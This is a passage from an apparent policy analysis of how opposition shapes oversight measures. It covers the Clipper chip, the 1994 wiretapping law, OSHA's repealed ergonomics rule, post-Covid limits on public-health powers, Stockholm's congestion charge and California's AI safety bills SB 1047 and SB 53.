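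The Charter of 1830 declared that censorship could never return, and a new election law raised the number of voters to about 166,000. In 1835, after someone tried to assassinate Louis-Philippe, his government increased the deposits newspapers had to pay and required prior approval for drawings and plays. It didn't bring back prior approval for newspapers, so the press remained freer from direct control than before the ordinances. The workers still had no vote, and when silk weavers in Lyon rebelled over pay in 1831, the new government sent in the army.

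### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip scrambled telephone calls but let the US government unscramble them. The Clinton administration announced it on April 16, 1993, after AT&T had developed a telephone scrambler that the police couldn't break. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had designed the chip around a secret encryption method called Skipjack. Skipjack used 80-bit keys, which gave it about 16 million times as many possible keys as the government's existing standard.

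The government's access depended on key escrow, an arrangement in which someone else holds a copy of the key. Each chip had its own permanent key. The government split it into two parts, each useless without the other, and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and one to an office of the Treasury. A wiretap would then work as follows:

1. Two telephones agree on a fresh key for the call, and their chips use it to scramble the conversation.
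2. Each chip also sends a block of 128 bits, the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contains the chip's serial number, a copy of the call's key locked with the chip's permanent key, and a 16-bit checksum that lets the receiving chip confirm that the field is valid.
3. Police with a court order record the call and read the serial number, using a key common to all Clipper chips.
4. The police send the serial number to NIST and the Treasury, which each supply half of the permanent key.
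5. The police join the halves, unlock the call's key and listen.

The government wanted Americans to have good protection from thieves and foreign spies without losing its own ability to listen. Courts authorized 919 wiretaps in 1992, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) considered them essential against organized crime and terrorism. Nobody had to use the Clipper chip, but the administration hoped that large government orders would lower its price, and it planned to let companies export Clipper devices more easily than other strong encryption, which US law treated as a weapon. It also persuaded AT&T to put the chip in its new telephone scramblers by promising to buy thousands of them.

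Cryptographers objected that they couldn't check a secret design. The NSA let five outside experts examine Skipjack, who found no weakness, but others wanted to check it themselves. A store of keys to everyone's telephone would also attract thieves and corrupt officials. Serious criminals could buy other encryption products, which made people suspect that the government would eventually ban the alternatives. In 1995 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) obtained documents that supported this suspicion, in which the FBI and other agencies had concluded that a voluntary scheme wouldn't be enough.

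Civil libertarians objected that both holders of the keys belonged to the executive branch, which would also be requesting them. The rules for releasing keys stated that they gave no rights to a person whose calls the police had intercepted. Conservatives could share this objection. William Safire, a former Nixon speechwriter whom Nixon's White House had wiretapped, attacked the plan in his *New York Times* column.

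Computer firms worried about sales because export rules limited most of the software they sold abroad to weak 40-bit keys, while foreign competitors had no such limit. A Clipper chip would be strong enough, but a German bank, for example, had no reason to buy equipment to which American officials held the keys. Opponents in Congress included the Democrats Patrick Leahy and Maria Cantwell. Cantwell, whose Seattle-area district included Microsoft, introduced a bill in 1993 to loosen the export rules. The Republicans Conrad Burns and Bob Goodlatte introduced similar bills in 1996.

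NIST received about 320 comments on the proposed standard, almost all hostile, and adopted it anyway in February 1994. Nearly 50,000 people signed an electronic petition against it. In a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans that March, two thirds said protecting the privacy of telephone calls was more important than preserving police wiretaps, and 80% opposed Clipper after the interviewer described it. Most of them had probably never thought about it before, so the poll shows that the public would accept the opponents' argument, but not that people were outraged.

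In June 1994 the *New York Times* reported on its front page a flaw that Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, had found in the system. Blaze had tested a computer card that used the same escrow method. A receiving device would accept any access field with the right 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so he could send the card random fields until it accepted one. This took 42 minutes on average. The police would later find a meaningless serial number and no usable key, so a criminal could have the NSA's strong encryption without the escrow.

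The flaw didn't let anyone eavesdrop. Exploiting it took 42 minutes, and few people would wait that long to make a phone call, so it was more useful for email. But it did serious political damage, because the government had asked people to trust a design they couldn't inspect, and an outsider had found a mistake soon after getting a working device.

Vice President Al Gore wrote to Cantwell in July 1994 that the administration would limit Clipper to telephone communications and look for an alternative for computers that used a public algorithm and let private firms hold the keys. Cantwell in turn dropped her export proposal. AT&T sold few Clipper telephones apart from about 9,000 that the government had ordered, and by 1996 the chip had failed commercially. The administration's later escrow proposals, which critics called Clipper II and Clipper III, also failed. In September 1999 the White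 House announced that it would lift most limits on exporting encryption.

The US government therefore had less control over encryption in 2000 than in 1993, though Clipper was only partly responsible. Strong encryption software was already free on the internet, foreign firms were selling it, and online shops needed it to protect credit card numbers, so the export limits would probably have fallen eventually. But Clipper brought together people who then fought those limits for the rest of the decade. It also became a standard example in warnings against government access to technology. The chipmaker Nvidia cited it in 2025 when arguing against building controls into AI chips.

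### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the FTC, describes another way for unlike groups to end up on the same side. Some American states and counties banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The two groups didn't need to meet, because a politician could take the bootleggers' money and quote the Baptists in his speeches.

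Yandle wanted to explain why regulations pass, but the same reasoning applies to opposition. An official can more easily dismiss a software company that complains about lost sales than a civil liberties group that complains about wiretaps. But the civil liberties group can't afford many lobbyists and has no factories in anyone's district. Software companies had both, and they could give members of Congress estimates of the sales and jobs that would be lost under export limits. Each side gained something it lacked, even though a company that cared only about exports might have been content with escrow if foreigners had been willing to buy it.

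The fights over the FTC show how much it helps an industry to have an ally who objects on principle. The *Washington Post*, which had no stake in sugar, made it respectable for members of Congress to oppose the plan to restrict advertising to children. Funeral directors had no such ally and failed to stop the rule requiring them to provide price lists.

An alliance can also harm the partner acting on principle. British newspapers cited Max Mosley's funding of the press regulator Impress to discredit it, and a privacy group that takes money from software firms is open to the same attack. Such attacks can be unfair, because an argument can be true even if someone profits from it.

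Yandle's idea is easy to apply after the fact, since almost every coalition contains some people with a financial stake and some with principles, and many people have both. Newspaper owners who opposed section 40 stood to lose money and may also have sincerely believed in a free press. A better test is what objectors do when the government removes the cost to them but leaves the matter of principle unresolved. Those who objected because of the money should then drop their opposition.

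### Concessions that split a coalition

Weingast's game shows why a government would want to make such an offer. A ruler who wrongs both groups gets 12 points if they submit and nothing if they both resist. If he stops wronging B and gives it a point, he gets a certain 8 points. He should prefer this whenever he thinks the chance of joint resistance is above one in three. A government can likewise start with a broad measure, see who objects, and exempt the objectors it most needs.

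Weingast's *The Political Impediments to Economic Reform* describes how a government is likely to treat groups according to how much it needs their support. It looks after the core supporters it can't survive without, and bargains with just enough marginal supporters to stay in power. It can safely neglect supporters it doesn't need, and it usually treats outright opponents as a source of tax revenue. His examples are mostly developing countries, but a US administration that needs votes from a few members of Congress has similar reasons to satisfy the largest employers in their districts first.

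While Clipper was failing, Congress passed a different wiretapping law by splitting the law's opponents. New digital telephone networks were harder to tap, and in 1992 the FBI had proposed requiring companies to build in wiretap access. Telephone companies, computer firms and civil libertarians all objected, and no member of Congress would sponsor the bill. The version that passed in October 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, included concessions to most of these opponents. It authorized $500 million to pay telephone companies for changing their existing equipment, and it exempted online services. It also left customers free to use any encryption and strengthened the legal protection of some electronic records.

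The telephone companies stopped fighting the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that had helped negotiate the exemptions, accepted it as the best available, while EPIC and the American Civil Liberties Union continued to oppose it. The Foundation's members were so divided over the compromise that its policy director, Jerry Berman, left within months and started another organization. Leahy, one of Clipper's leading critics in the Senate, sponsored the act. By Yandle's test, the telephone companies were bootleggers. The concessions also divided the Baptists over whether a partial victory was worth having.

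The administration tried something similar with encryption in October 1996. Companies could export software with 56-bit keys, instead of 40-bit ones, if they promised to develop products that allowed key recovery. IBM and ten other companies formed an alliance the next day to work on such products, but others, including Microsoft, kept lobbying to end the limits. The offer lasted only two years, and a company had to show progress every six months to keep its permission. In return it would have to sell products that many of its customers didn't want.

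A short, conditional permission is a poor way to win over opponents, for a reason Weingast gives in his work on economic reform. A group considering giving up its opposition has to weigh what the government promises against the chance that the promise won't last. Groups outside the government's base should be especially wary, because they have no way to punish it for breaking the promise. The money in the 1994 act was fairly safe, since Congress had written it into law and the companies could see which equipment it covered. The exemption for online services proved less secure. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the act to broadband internet providers and many internet telephone services, and a court upheld the decision the following year.

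## What opposition does to a measure, and when it fades

Congress ended the telephone companies' fight against the 1994 wiretapping law by paying them and narrowing the law. Opponents who hold out can sometimes win much larger concessions. Officials can concede in several ways, some of which leave the measure formally in place.

| What happens | Example | What the law still provides |
|---|---|---|
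| Withdrawal | The FTC closed its proceeding on children's advertising in 1981 | No rule |
| Repeal | Congress overturned a rule on workplace ergonomics in 2001 | No rule, and a limit on writing another |
| Narrowing | New York cut its planned toll for driving into Manhattan from $15 to $9 | A weaker rule |
| Loss of funds | Congress used spending bills in the 1990s to stop work on the ergonomics rule | The power to make a rule, but no money to use it |
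| Non-enforcement | Some county sheriffs refused to enforce mask orders in 2020 | The full rule |
| Evasion | Drivers disconnected their seat-belt interlocks | The full rule |
| Reluctance to try again | Edinburgh still had no congestion charge twenty years after its voters rejected one in 2005 | The full power to make a rule |

Counting only repeals misses most of these effects. Reluctance is the hardest to detect, because there is nothing to count when a regulator has stopped proposing rules.

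Narrowing a measure can also rescue it. As Trotter (2026) recounts in *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing*, New York's governor paused the $15 Manhattan toll after Donald Trump made it a major political controversy, then revived it at $9. The lower toll deters more drivers than having no toll would.

Opposition can also come from a measure's own effects. In 2015 the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described three forms of this self-undermining feedback. First, a policy may cause unexpected losses, and the losers may already be organized. Second, voters tend to feel a loss more than an equal gain, so ambitious politicians have a reason to publicize a policy's losses. Third, more alternatives may emerge, giving people who dislike the policy something else to support. The seat-belt chime may have helped end the interlock in this third way,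 because it let members of Congress vote for a reminder rather than against seat belts.

Patashnik treats backlash as an extreme case of this feedback. Milder cases can take decades and never attract much notice. Feedback can also strengthen support for a policy, as when pensioners defend the pension system they depend on. Galvin (2020) points out that a policy may win over its earlier opponents, but not automatically, and that policymakers may have little influence over whether it does. Oversight measures are at a disadvantage because the people they protect often don't know they are protected.

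### The ergonomics rule

Heavy lifting and constant repetition on the job can injure workers' backs, wrists and shoulders. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplace safety, believed that badly designed jobs accounted for perhaps a third of what employers paid under state workers' compensation laws. In *Ergonomics in the Workplace*, a report for Congress, Rappaport (2002) notes that workplaces vary so much that any comprehensive standard would probably have to be complex and costly, and that scientists didn't fully understand the injuries.

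OSHA began work on an ergonomics standard in 1990, under Labor Secretary Elizabeth Dole. Congress repeatedly used spending bills to delay it. In 2000 President Clinton vowed to veto another such bill, according to Relias Media's *In a flash, Congress kills ergo legislation, ending decade of OSHA action*. OSHA issued the rule on November 14, 2000, a week after a presidential election whose result was still in dispute. It took effect on January 16, 2001, four days before George W. Bush became president.

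The rule covered about 100 million workers. If a worker reported an injury that the job could have caused, and the job was risky enough, the employer had to find the hazard and reduce it. An injured worker who had to stop work would get 90% of normal pay for up to 90 days. OSHA estimated the cost to employers at $4.5 billion a year and the savings at about twice that, but business groups expected far higher costs. According to the Congressional Record, one opponent complained in the House that the pay requirement created a parallel compensation system and trampled on the states' right to define a work injury.

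Both sides were well organized, as Wilson's theory would predict for a fight between employers and unions. The National Coalition on Ergonomics represented 51 trade groups, and the AFL-CIO defended the rule. Opponents sued at once, but the Congressional Review Act of 1996 soon gave them a faster route. The act lets Congress overturn a recent rule by a simple majority in each house, without a Senate filibuster, if the president signs the resolution. ISHN's *It's all over for OSHA's ergo rule* reports that Congress had never used the act before. The Senate voted 56–44 for repeal, with six Democrats joining all fifty Republicans, and the House voted 223–206. Bush signed the resolution on March 20, and OSHA's *Ergonomics Program* (2001) formally removed the rule a month later.

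OSHA ended up with less authority than it had before it issued the rule. Before, it was free to write an ergonomics standard, but the act forbids an agency to reissue an overturned rule in "substantially the same form", or to issue a new one that is substantially the same, unless Congress passes a law allowing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review of Agency Rulemaking* (2003) lists the breadth of this ban among the act's uncertainties.

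Supporters of repeal said they still planned to address ergonomics. Labor Secretary Elaine Chao said she intended to pursue a comprehensive approach that included new rulemaking, and Bush promised to work with Congress, business and workers, according to a bulletin from the law firm Gordon Feinblatt. In 2002 Chao's department chose voluntary guidelines instead. OSHA has never proposed another general ergonomics standard, so it has never tested the ban. In 2010 it proposed only that employers record these injuries in a separate column of the injury log they already kept. It withdrew even this monitoring measure the next year, saying it needed to hear more from small businesses.

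Business opposition only partly explains the repeal of the ergonomics rule, and the rule's timing may have mattered as much as its severity. Business groups had fought the rule for ten years without killing it. If OSHA had issued it in 1999, Clinton could have vetoed its repeal. Al Gore would presumably have vetoed the 2001 resolution if he had won a few hundred more votes in Florida. The Congressional Research Service counted 19 resolutions of disapproval since April 1996, of which only the ergonomics resolution passed, while more than 28,400 rules took effect. Congress overturned another 16 rules in 2017 and 2018, after the presidency had again passed from a Democrat to a Republican.

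### Public-health powers after 2020

During the Covid-19 pandemic, American governors and health officials closed businesses, limited gatherings and required masks, mostly under emergency powers legislatures had granted long before. Many legislatures then cut those powers. The Center for Public Health Law Research's *Tracking Public Health Authority Changes* (2023) counts 1,531 bills on emergency health authority that state legislators introduced between January 2021 and May 20, 2022. Of these, 191 became law, seven over a governor's veto. Sixty-five laws in 25 states limited emergency authority, and 17 laws in 12 states strengthened public health.

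The number of states that have limited public health powers depends on the definition. The Center for Public Health Law Research's *Nearly Half of All States Have Now Passed Laws Limiting Authority* (2022) gives 21, because it counts only laws in effect that limited state executives' emergency orders. A Kaiser Health News review, which Truthout republished as *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers During Pandemic*, used a broader definition.

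Route Fifty's *The States With New Restrictions on Public Health Emergency Powers* (2021) describes laws that limited how long an emergency order could last, let the legislature end it, or narrowed what it could cover. Kentucky made many emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the legislature extended them. Ohio's legislature overrode a veto by a governor from the majority's own party to give itself the power to cancel health orders. North Dakota barred state officials from requiring masks. Pennsylvania's voters amended the state constitution so that a governor's disaster declaration would lapse after 21 days without the legislature's consent, a change that a later legislature can't easily undo. Of the 19 states that had acted by November 2021, 11 restricted the governor, the state health agency and local health agencies alike, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2022).

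Counting these laws overstates the effect of some of them. New York's mostly took back extra powers that the legislature had given Governor Andrew Cuomo in March 2020, so it left the governor with roughly the powers he had before then. Elsewhere, the laws left officials with less power to respond to the next epidemic than they had in 2019.

The public's anger was real, and organized groups directed it. According to Truthout, a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers, appears to have inspired dozens of state bills. In North Dakota, no state health director argued against the new limits, because three had resigned in 2020. But many legislators had their own reasons to pass these laws. They had watched governors rule by decree for a year, and each limit on a governor gave the legislature more power. Many were opponents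 themselves, so pressure from opponents only partly explains why they passed the laws.

### What would have happened otherwise

The losses of power in both cases came after strong measures, but this doesn't show that milder measures would have left more oversight. Suppose a country starts at 40 on the 0-to-100 scale used earlier for the strictness of oversight, and can choose between two laws. All the figures are invented.

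| | Level if the law lasts | Chance of repeal | Level after repeal | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict law | 75 | 40% | 30 | 57 |
| Mild law | 55 | 10% | 40 | 53.5 |

The strict law is four times as likely to be repealed, and repeal would leave the country worse off, with oversight falling from 40 to 30. The strict law is still the better choice on average as long as its chance of repeal is below about 48%. Someone who saw only the repeal might conclude that the law had been a mistake.

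Comparing similar places would tell us more, and California and Washington State come close for ergonomics rules. California's rule, adopted in 1997 and still in force, applies only after two workers doing the same job have suffered repetitive motion injuries within a year. Washington adopted a broader rule in 2000 that required employers to look for hazards before anyone was hurt. Business groups paid for a ballot measure against it, and in November 2003 voters repealed the rule and barred the state from writing another. The legislature lifted that ban only in 2023, and then only for high-risk industries.

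These two states support the fourth premise, but they are a very small sample and differed in more than their rules. California's rule may also have survived because it required so little of employers, in which case its survival is not much of an achievement.

The states that limited public-health powers were not always those that had imposed the strictest measures. Arkansas and North Dakota never ordered their residents to stay at home, yet both were among the first states to limit emergency powers. California, the first state to issue such an order, left its governor's powers largely intact, and 62% of its voters rejected an attempt to recall him in 2021. The party in control of the legislature seems to have mattered more than the strictness of the state's own measures. But the dispute was national, so no unaffected state can serve as a comparison. People in Arkansas, for example, were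 also reacting to news from California and to federal vaccine mandates.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

In Stockholm, opposition to a congestion charge faded within about two years. The charge was only a partial restriction, since anyone who paid could still drive, but it made people pay for something they had done for free.

Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised that there would be no road tolls. The national Social Democrats then needed the Green party's support to govern, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charges in return. A furious debate followed (Eliasson, 2014, *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*). Opponents asked for a referendum because they expected to win it, and politicians scheduled it for September 2006, after the trial.

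Stockholm's congestion charge trial ran from January 3 to July 31, 2006. Cameras at 18 points around the inner city photographed number plates, and drivers paid one or two euros for each crossing on weekdays, up to six euros a day. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%. In six surveys, residents said how they would vote on the charge.

| Date | Share who would vote yes, without the undecided |
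|---|---|
| 2004 | 43% |
| 2005, just before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006, during the trial | 53% |
| December 2007, after the charge had returned | 65% |
| 2010 | 67% |
| 2011 | 68% |

In the referendum, 53% voted yes. Several suburban municipalities held their own votes, which had no legal force, and including them would have produced a majority against. But these votes took place only in municipalities where polls already showed opposition.

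The 2007 and 2010 surveys covered only the city, where support was about three points higher than in the wider county, but that difference is far too small to explain the rise. The rise also does not seem to reflect a general change in attitudes to driving. *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (2014) compares Stockholm with two cities that had no charge, which Eliasson identifies as Helsinki and Lyon. Opinion in all three was similar before Stockholm's charge began, but support was much higher in Stockholm afterward, even when the researchers allowed for other influences.

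Eliasson's surveys provide little evidence that people changed their minds because the charge worked better than they had expected, as most commentators thought. Belief in the charge's benefits rose somewhat in 2006 but was back near its 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Self-interest doesn't explain the change either, because support among the drivers who paid the charge most often rose from 15% to 53%.

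Gothenburg introduced a congestion charge in 2013. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton surveyed residents before and after. In *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (2016), they attributed most of the rise in support to status quo bias, a preference for things as they are, and none of it to benefits larger than people had expected. Hess and Börjesson reached a similar conclusion from data on four cities in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (2019). A person with status quo bias opposes introducing the charge and later opposes removing it.

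Eliasson puts more weight on how the argument changed. Before the trial, campaigners on both sides treated the charge as a moral question, and hostile talk about cars may have put off drivers who would never have had to pay. Support fell most among these drivers between 2004 and 2005. After the referendum, it was hard to call the charge undemocratic, politicians promised the revenue to a new motorway around the city, and the charge became a dull technical matter. These explanations are compatible and hard to separate using surveys taken a year or more apart.

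People also forgot that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive that year. When the next survey asked about the same period, only 13% said so.

If status quo bias explains most of the change, opposition should fade for bad measures as well as good ones, provided they last long enough for people to get used to them. Growing support would therefore not prove that a measure was wise. The finding applies better to the public than to an industry, because an industry's costs recur every year.

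The change was not permanent either. Support fell after Sweden raised and extended the Stockholm charge in 2016. Börjesson (2017), in *Long-term effects of the Swedish congestion charges*, suggests that people trusted the government less, disliked how it planned to spend the money, saw little further effect on traffic and came to see the charge as just another tax.

### Reducing the risk of a backlash

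Patashnik lists eight strategies for preventing backlash. Two are mainly for social programs: making a program more favorable to the poor only once it is well established, and paying for it with taxes people hardly notice. The other six can apply to oversight too. Officials can assess the risk of a backlash while drafting the measure, and avoid threatening people's identity or status. They can look after wavering supporters as well as the party's base, and co-opt politicians from the other party. They can also divide the interest groups that oppose them or weaken the institutions those groups rely on.

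Stockholm's politicians did several of these things, partly by accident. Spending the revenue on a motorway reassured drivers that the city wasn't hostile to them, and it gave the conservative parties a reason to keep the charge. But a government can use the same methods to protect a harmful policy. Hiding costs, in particular, makes it harder for voters to judge what they are paying for.

*Trials.* Börjesson recommends a trial and advises against holding a referendum just before a charge begins. *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*, by the clean-transport campaign group T&E, contrasts Stockholm with Edinburgh, where residents clearly rejected a charge in a vote held before they had any experience of one. Stockholm's trial fits poorly with Laurin's theory that people resist a restriction while they can still hope to reverse it, because support rose during the trial even though everyone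 knew that voters could end the charge that September.

Trials are risky, though. Eliasson (2014) recalls in *The Stockholm congestion charges* that even some supporters feared a failed attempt would block the idea for years. A trial also works best for a measure whose benefits appear within months. In a seven-month trial of a rule against rare disasters, people would experience all of the rule's drawbacks but probably none of its benefits.

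In New York, opposition to the Manhattan toll fell without a trial period. In December 2024, 29% of the state's voters supported the toll and 51% opposed it, according to Siena College polls cited in Streetsblog Massachusetts's *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City's Roadways* (2026). By March 2025, about two months after the toll began, opposition had dropped to 40%, and voters in the city favored keeping it by 42% to 35%. Two prominent opponents lost their elections in November 2026, according to Streetsblog New York City's celebratory *Election Recap* (2026). Both outlets campaign for such tolls, and Democrats did well across the state that day, so the election is weak evidence of what voters thought of the toll.

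Phasing in a measure gives firms time to adapt, but it also gives opponents time to organize. Washington's ergonomics rule was to take effect in stages over several years, and voters repealed it before the state began to enforce it. In Stockholm, by contrast, support for the congestion charge was lowest just before it began and recovered once people were paying it. A long wait seems most dangerous when opponents can use it to force a vote.

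In 1833 the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire. It paid the slave owners £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. The law immediately freed only children under six and made the others work as "apprentices", whom it planned to release in two stages, in 1838 and 1840. An article in Policy Options says that many abolitionists accepted these terms to get the law through the House of Lords, where plantation owners were strongly represented. They were probably right that the terms were necessary, but nobody tested a bill without the money.

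Taxpayers also have to accept the compensation they fund. In *Buy-in for Buyouts*, Arel-Bundock and Pelc (2023) used survey experiments to study public support for paying off interest groups that block reform, such as the coal industry, and found that attitudes varied systematically with party. Such payments also give other groups an incentive to block reforms.

The evidence for the popular advice to make a policy's benefits visible is weaker than one might expect. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, a study of opinion on the Affordable Care Act, starts from the expectation that concrete personal benefits can make people aware of what a policy does for them, and that burdens such as taxes and restrictions also shape opinion. In Stockholm the benefits were about as visible as a policy's benefits can be, yet belief in them explained little of the change in opinion. Visible benefits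 may do more to give politicians an argument. In January 2026, according to amNewYork's *Congestion pricing*, Hochul told reporters that the toll's results were "extraordinary", based on figures that included an 11% drop in vehicles entering the zone.

Before a measure starts, a government can set rules for who will judge it, when, and by what standard. Stockholm's parties promised to obey the referendum, and the conservatives who won the 2006 election kept that promise by bringing back a congestion charge they had opposed. Such rules can also help a measure's opponents. The Congressional Review Act had been law for more than four years when the ergonomics rule was issued, and it gave the rule's opponents a quick way to repeal it.

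Referendums also work only if officials follow the result. In Gothenburg, 57% voted against the congestion charge in a non-binding referendum in September 2014. The city kept the charge, and the peak price went up four months later. Support then declined, though the surveys can't show whether residents minded the higher price more than the city's decision to disregard the vote.

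## Laws on AI developers and the opposition to them, 2023 to 2026

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's first bill on advanced AI, Senate Bill 1047, in February 2024. The version that passed in August, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Few if any models were that large at the time. A trial period like Stockholm's could not have won over the bill's opponents, because the disasters it was meant to prevent had never happened.

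Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack or other crime by the model. Besides these restrictions, the bill contained a good deal of monitoring, including a yearly audit by an outside firm from 2026 and a duty to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

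If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

Wiener had already made concessions by then. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the early bill had no cost threshold and could also cover a model trained with less computing power. Legislators later dropped plans for a new regulatory division and for criminal penalties for lying to it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had asked for several of the changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

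### Who fought SB 1047

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against the bill, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. They had a clear financial interest in defeating it, but they also made arguments against it. A Meta executive told lawmakers, in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that the bill relied on standards that did not exist and would endanger the open-source models that startups depend on.

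Anyone can download and modify an open-source model, and developers of these models objected to being liable for other people's changes. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) that a developer who had tested a model properly could still be liable if someone else altered it and caused harm. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that favors open development, also warned of undue burdens on open-source work.

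The bill's text partly supports its opponents. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to disable copies on other people's computers. But the developer had to take reasonable care that modified copies didn't cause critical harm, and the bill's definition of a modification included removing the model's safeguards. Someone who spent more than $10 million on retraining could become responsible as a developer themselves. Removing safeguards usually costs far less than that, so the original developer would have had to anticipate it. Supporters could reply that this was the bill's purpose, since nobody can recall a dangerous model after releasing it.

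Some academics objected too, most prominently Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. The New Republic points out that Li also ran a $1 billion startup whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz. She may have had both moral and financial reasons to object, which would make her both a Baptist and a bootlegger in Yandle's terms.

More surprisingly, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill by Wiener, a fellow Democrat. Zoe Lofgren, who led them, had told Wiener in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that the bill addressed hypothetical risks and largely ignored proven ones such as discrimination and misinformation. In their joint letter, the eight added that methods for testing AI were still at an early stage. Wiener called the complaint about neglected risks "bad-faith whataboutism". California already had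 laws against several of the harms they listed, and one bill doesn't have to cover every harm. Their point about testing methods was stronger, because the bill asked auditors and developers to judge risks that nobody knew how to measure well.

NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) made a more basic objection, that the state should punish people who misuse AI and not regulate its development. NetChoice, a technology trade association, signed the letter with groups that described themselves as coming from across the ideological spectrum.

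The bill also had considerable support, including from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), Elon Musk backed it even though he owned an AI company, and the Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15, though Nancy Pelosi criticized it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored smaller models that might prove just as dangerous, which is a reason to regulate more developers. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, which is instead a reason to regulate less. He agreed that there was a problem and that California had a role in solving it, and he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month.

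Newsom didn't mention the opponents in his veto message, but he repeated some of their points about innovation and the immaturity of the science. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The opposition was probably one important reason for the veto.

### What SB 53 kept

Newsom asked a working group, which included Li, to advise on a better law. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the group's recommendations mostly mirrored the policies he had just vetoed but included little on legal liability. Wiener revised a new bill, SB 53, to follow the group's report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The comparison below draws on the text of SB 1047 and on the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

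| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Security measures, a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Before release | No release if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A published report that summarizes the developer's risk assessments |
| Safety plan | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions, by developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
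| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Employees who report dangers | Protected from retaliation | Protected from retaliation |

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's restrictions but kept most of its monitoring. Congress had done much the same in 1974, when it banned the seat-belt interlock but strengthened carmakers' duty to report defects. SB 53 also added some monitoring by requiring large developers to assess the risks of models they use only internally and by letting members of the public report incidents to the state. But it cut penalties sharply. For a first violation, a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power would have risked a penalty of $100 million under SB 1047, compared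 with $1 million under SB 53.

The concessions split the bill's opponents, but along different lines from 1994, when the telephone companies stopped fighting the wiretapping law and civil liberties groups carried on. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) reports that several critics of SB 1047 praised its successor, including Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser. OpenAI, Google and Meta still lobbied against it, and Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly. OpenAI also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who had worked on the bill at the advocacy group Encode, for all his documents about it. OpenAI, which was in a lawsuit with Musk at the time, said it wanted to know who was funding its critics.

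The fight over SB 1047 was a backlash by Patashnik's definition, since it was widely noticed and a proposed policy change set it off. It was also ordinary lobbying, because much of the opposition came from the companies with the most to lose. But people with little or no money at stake also took part, which made it more than lobbying. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes "unlikely divisions and alliances" within universities, industry and government. The backlash was organizational rather than public, as ordinary Californians did not march against AI regulation. The resistance to SB 53 was quieter and looks like lobbying alone.

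The fourth premise fails here on a simple before-and-after comparison. California had no law on catastrophic risks from AI before Wiener's first bill, and by 2026 it had one. A milder bill might have passed in 2024, a year before SB 53 did. But the veto led to the working group, whose report gave Wiener a respectable basis for a second attempt, and SB 53 looked moderate partly because people remembered SB 1047.

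### Europe's delay

The European Union had already passed a much broader law. Its AI Act took effect in August 2024, but most of its duties were to start later, in stages. Bans on a few uses, such as scoring citizens by their social behavior, applied from February 2025. Duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as documenting their training, applied from August 2025. The largest set of duties, for "high-risk" uses, was to follow in August 2026 and August 2027. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, would have to manage the software's risks, keep records and make sure a person could oversee it.

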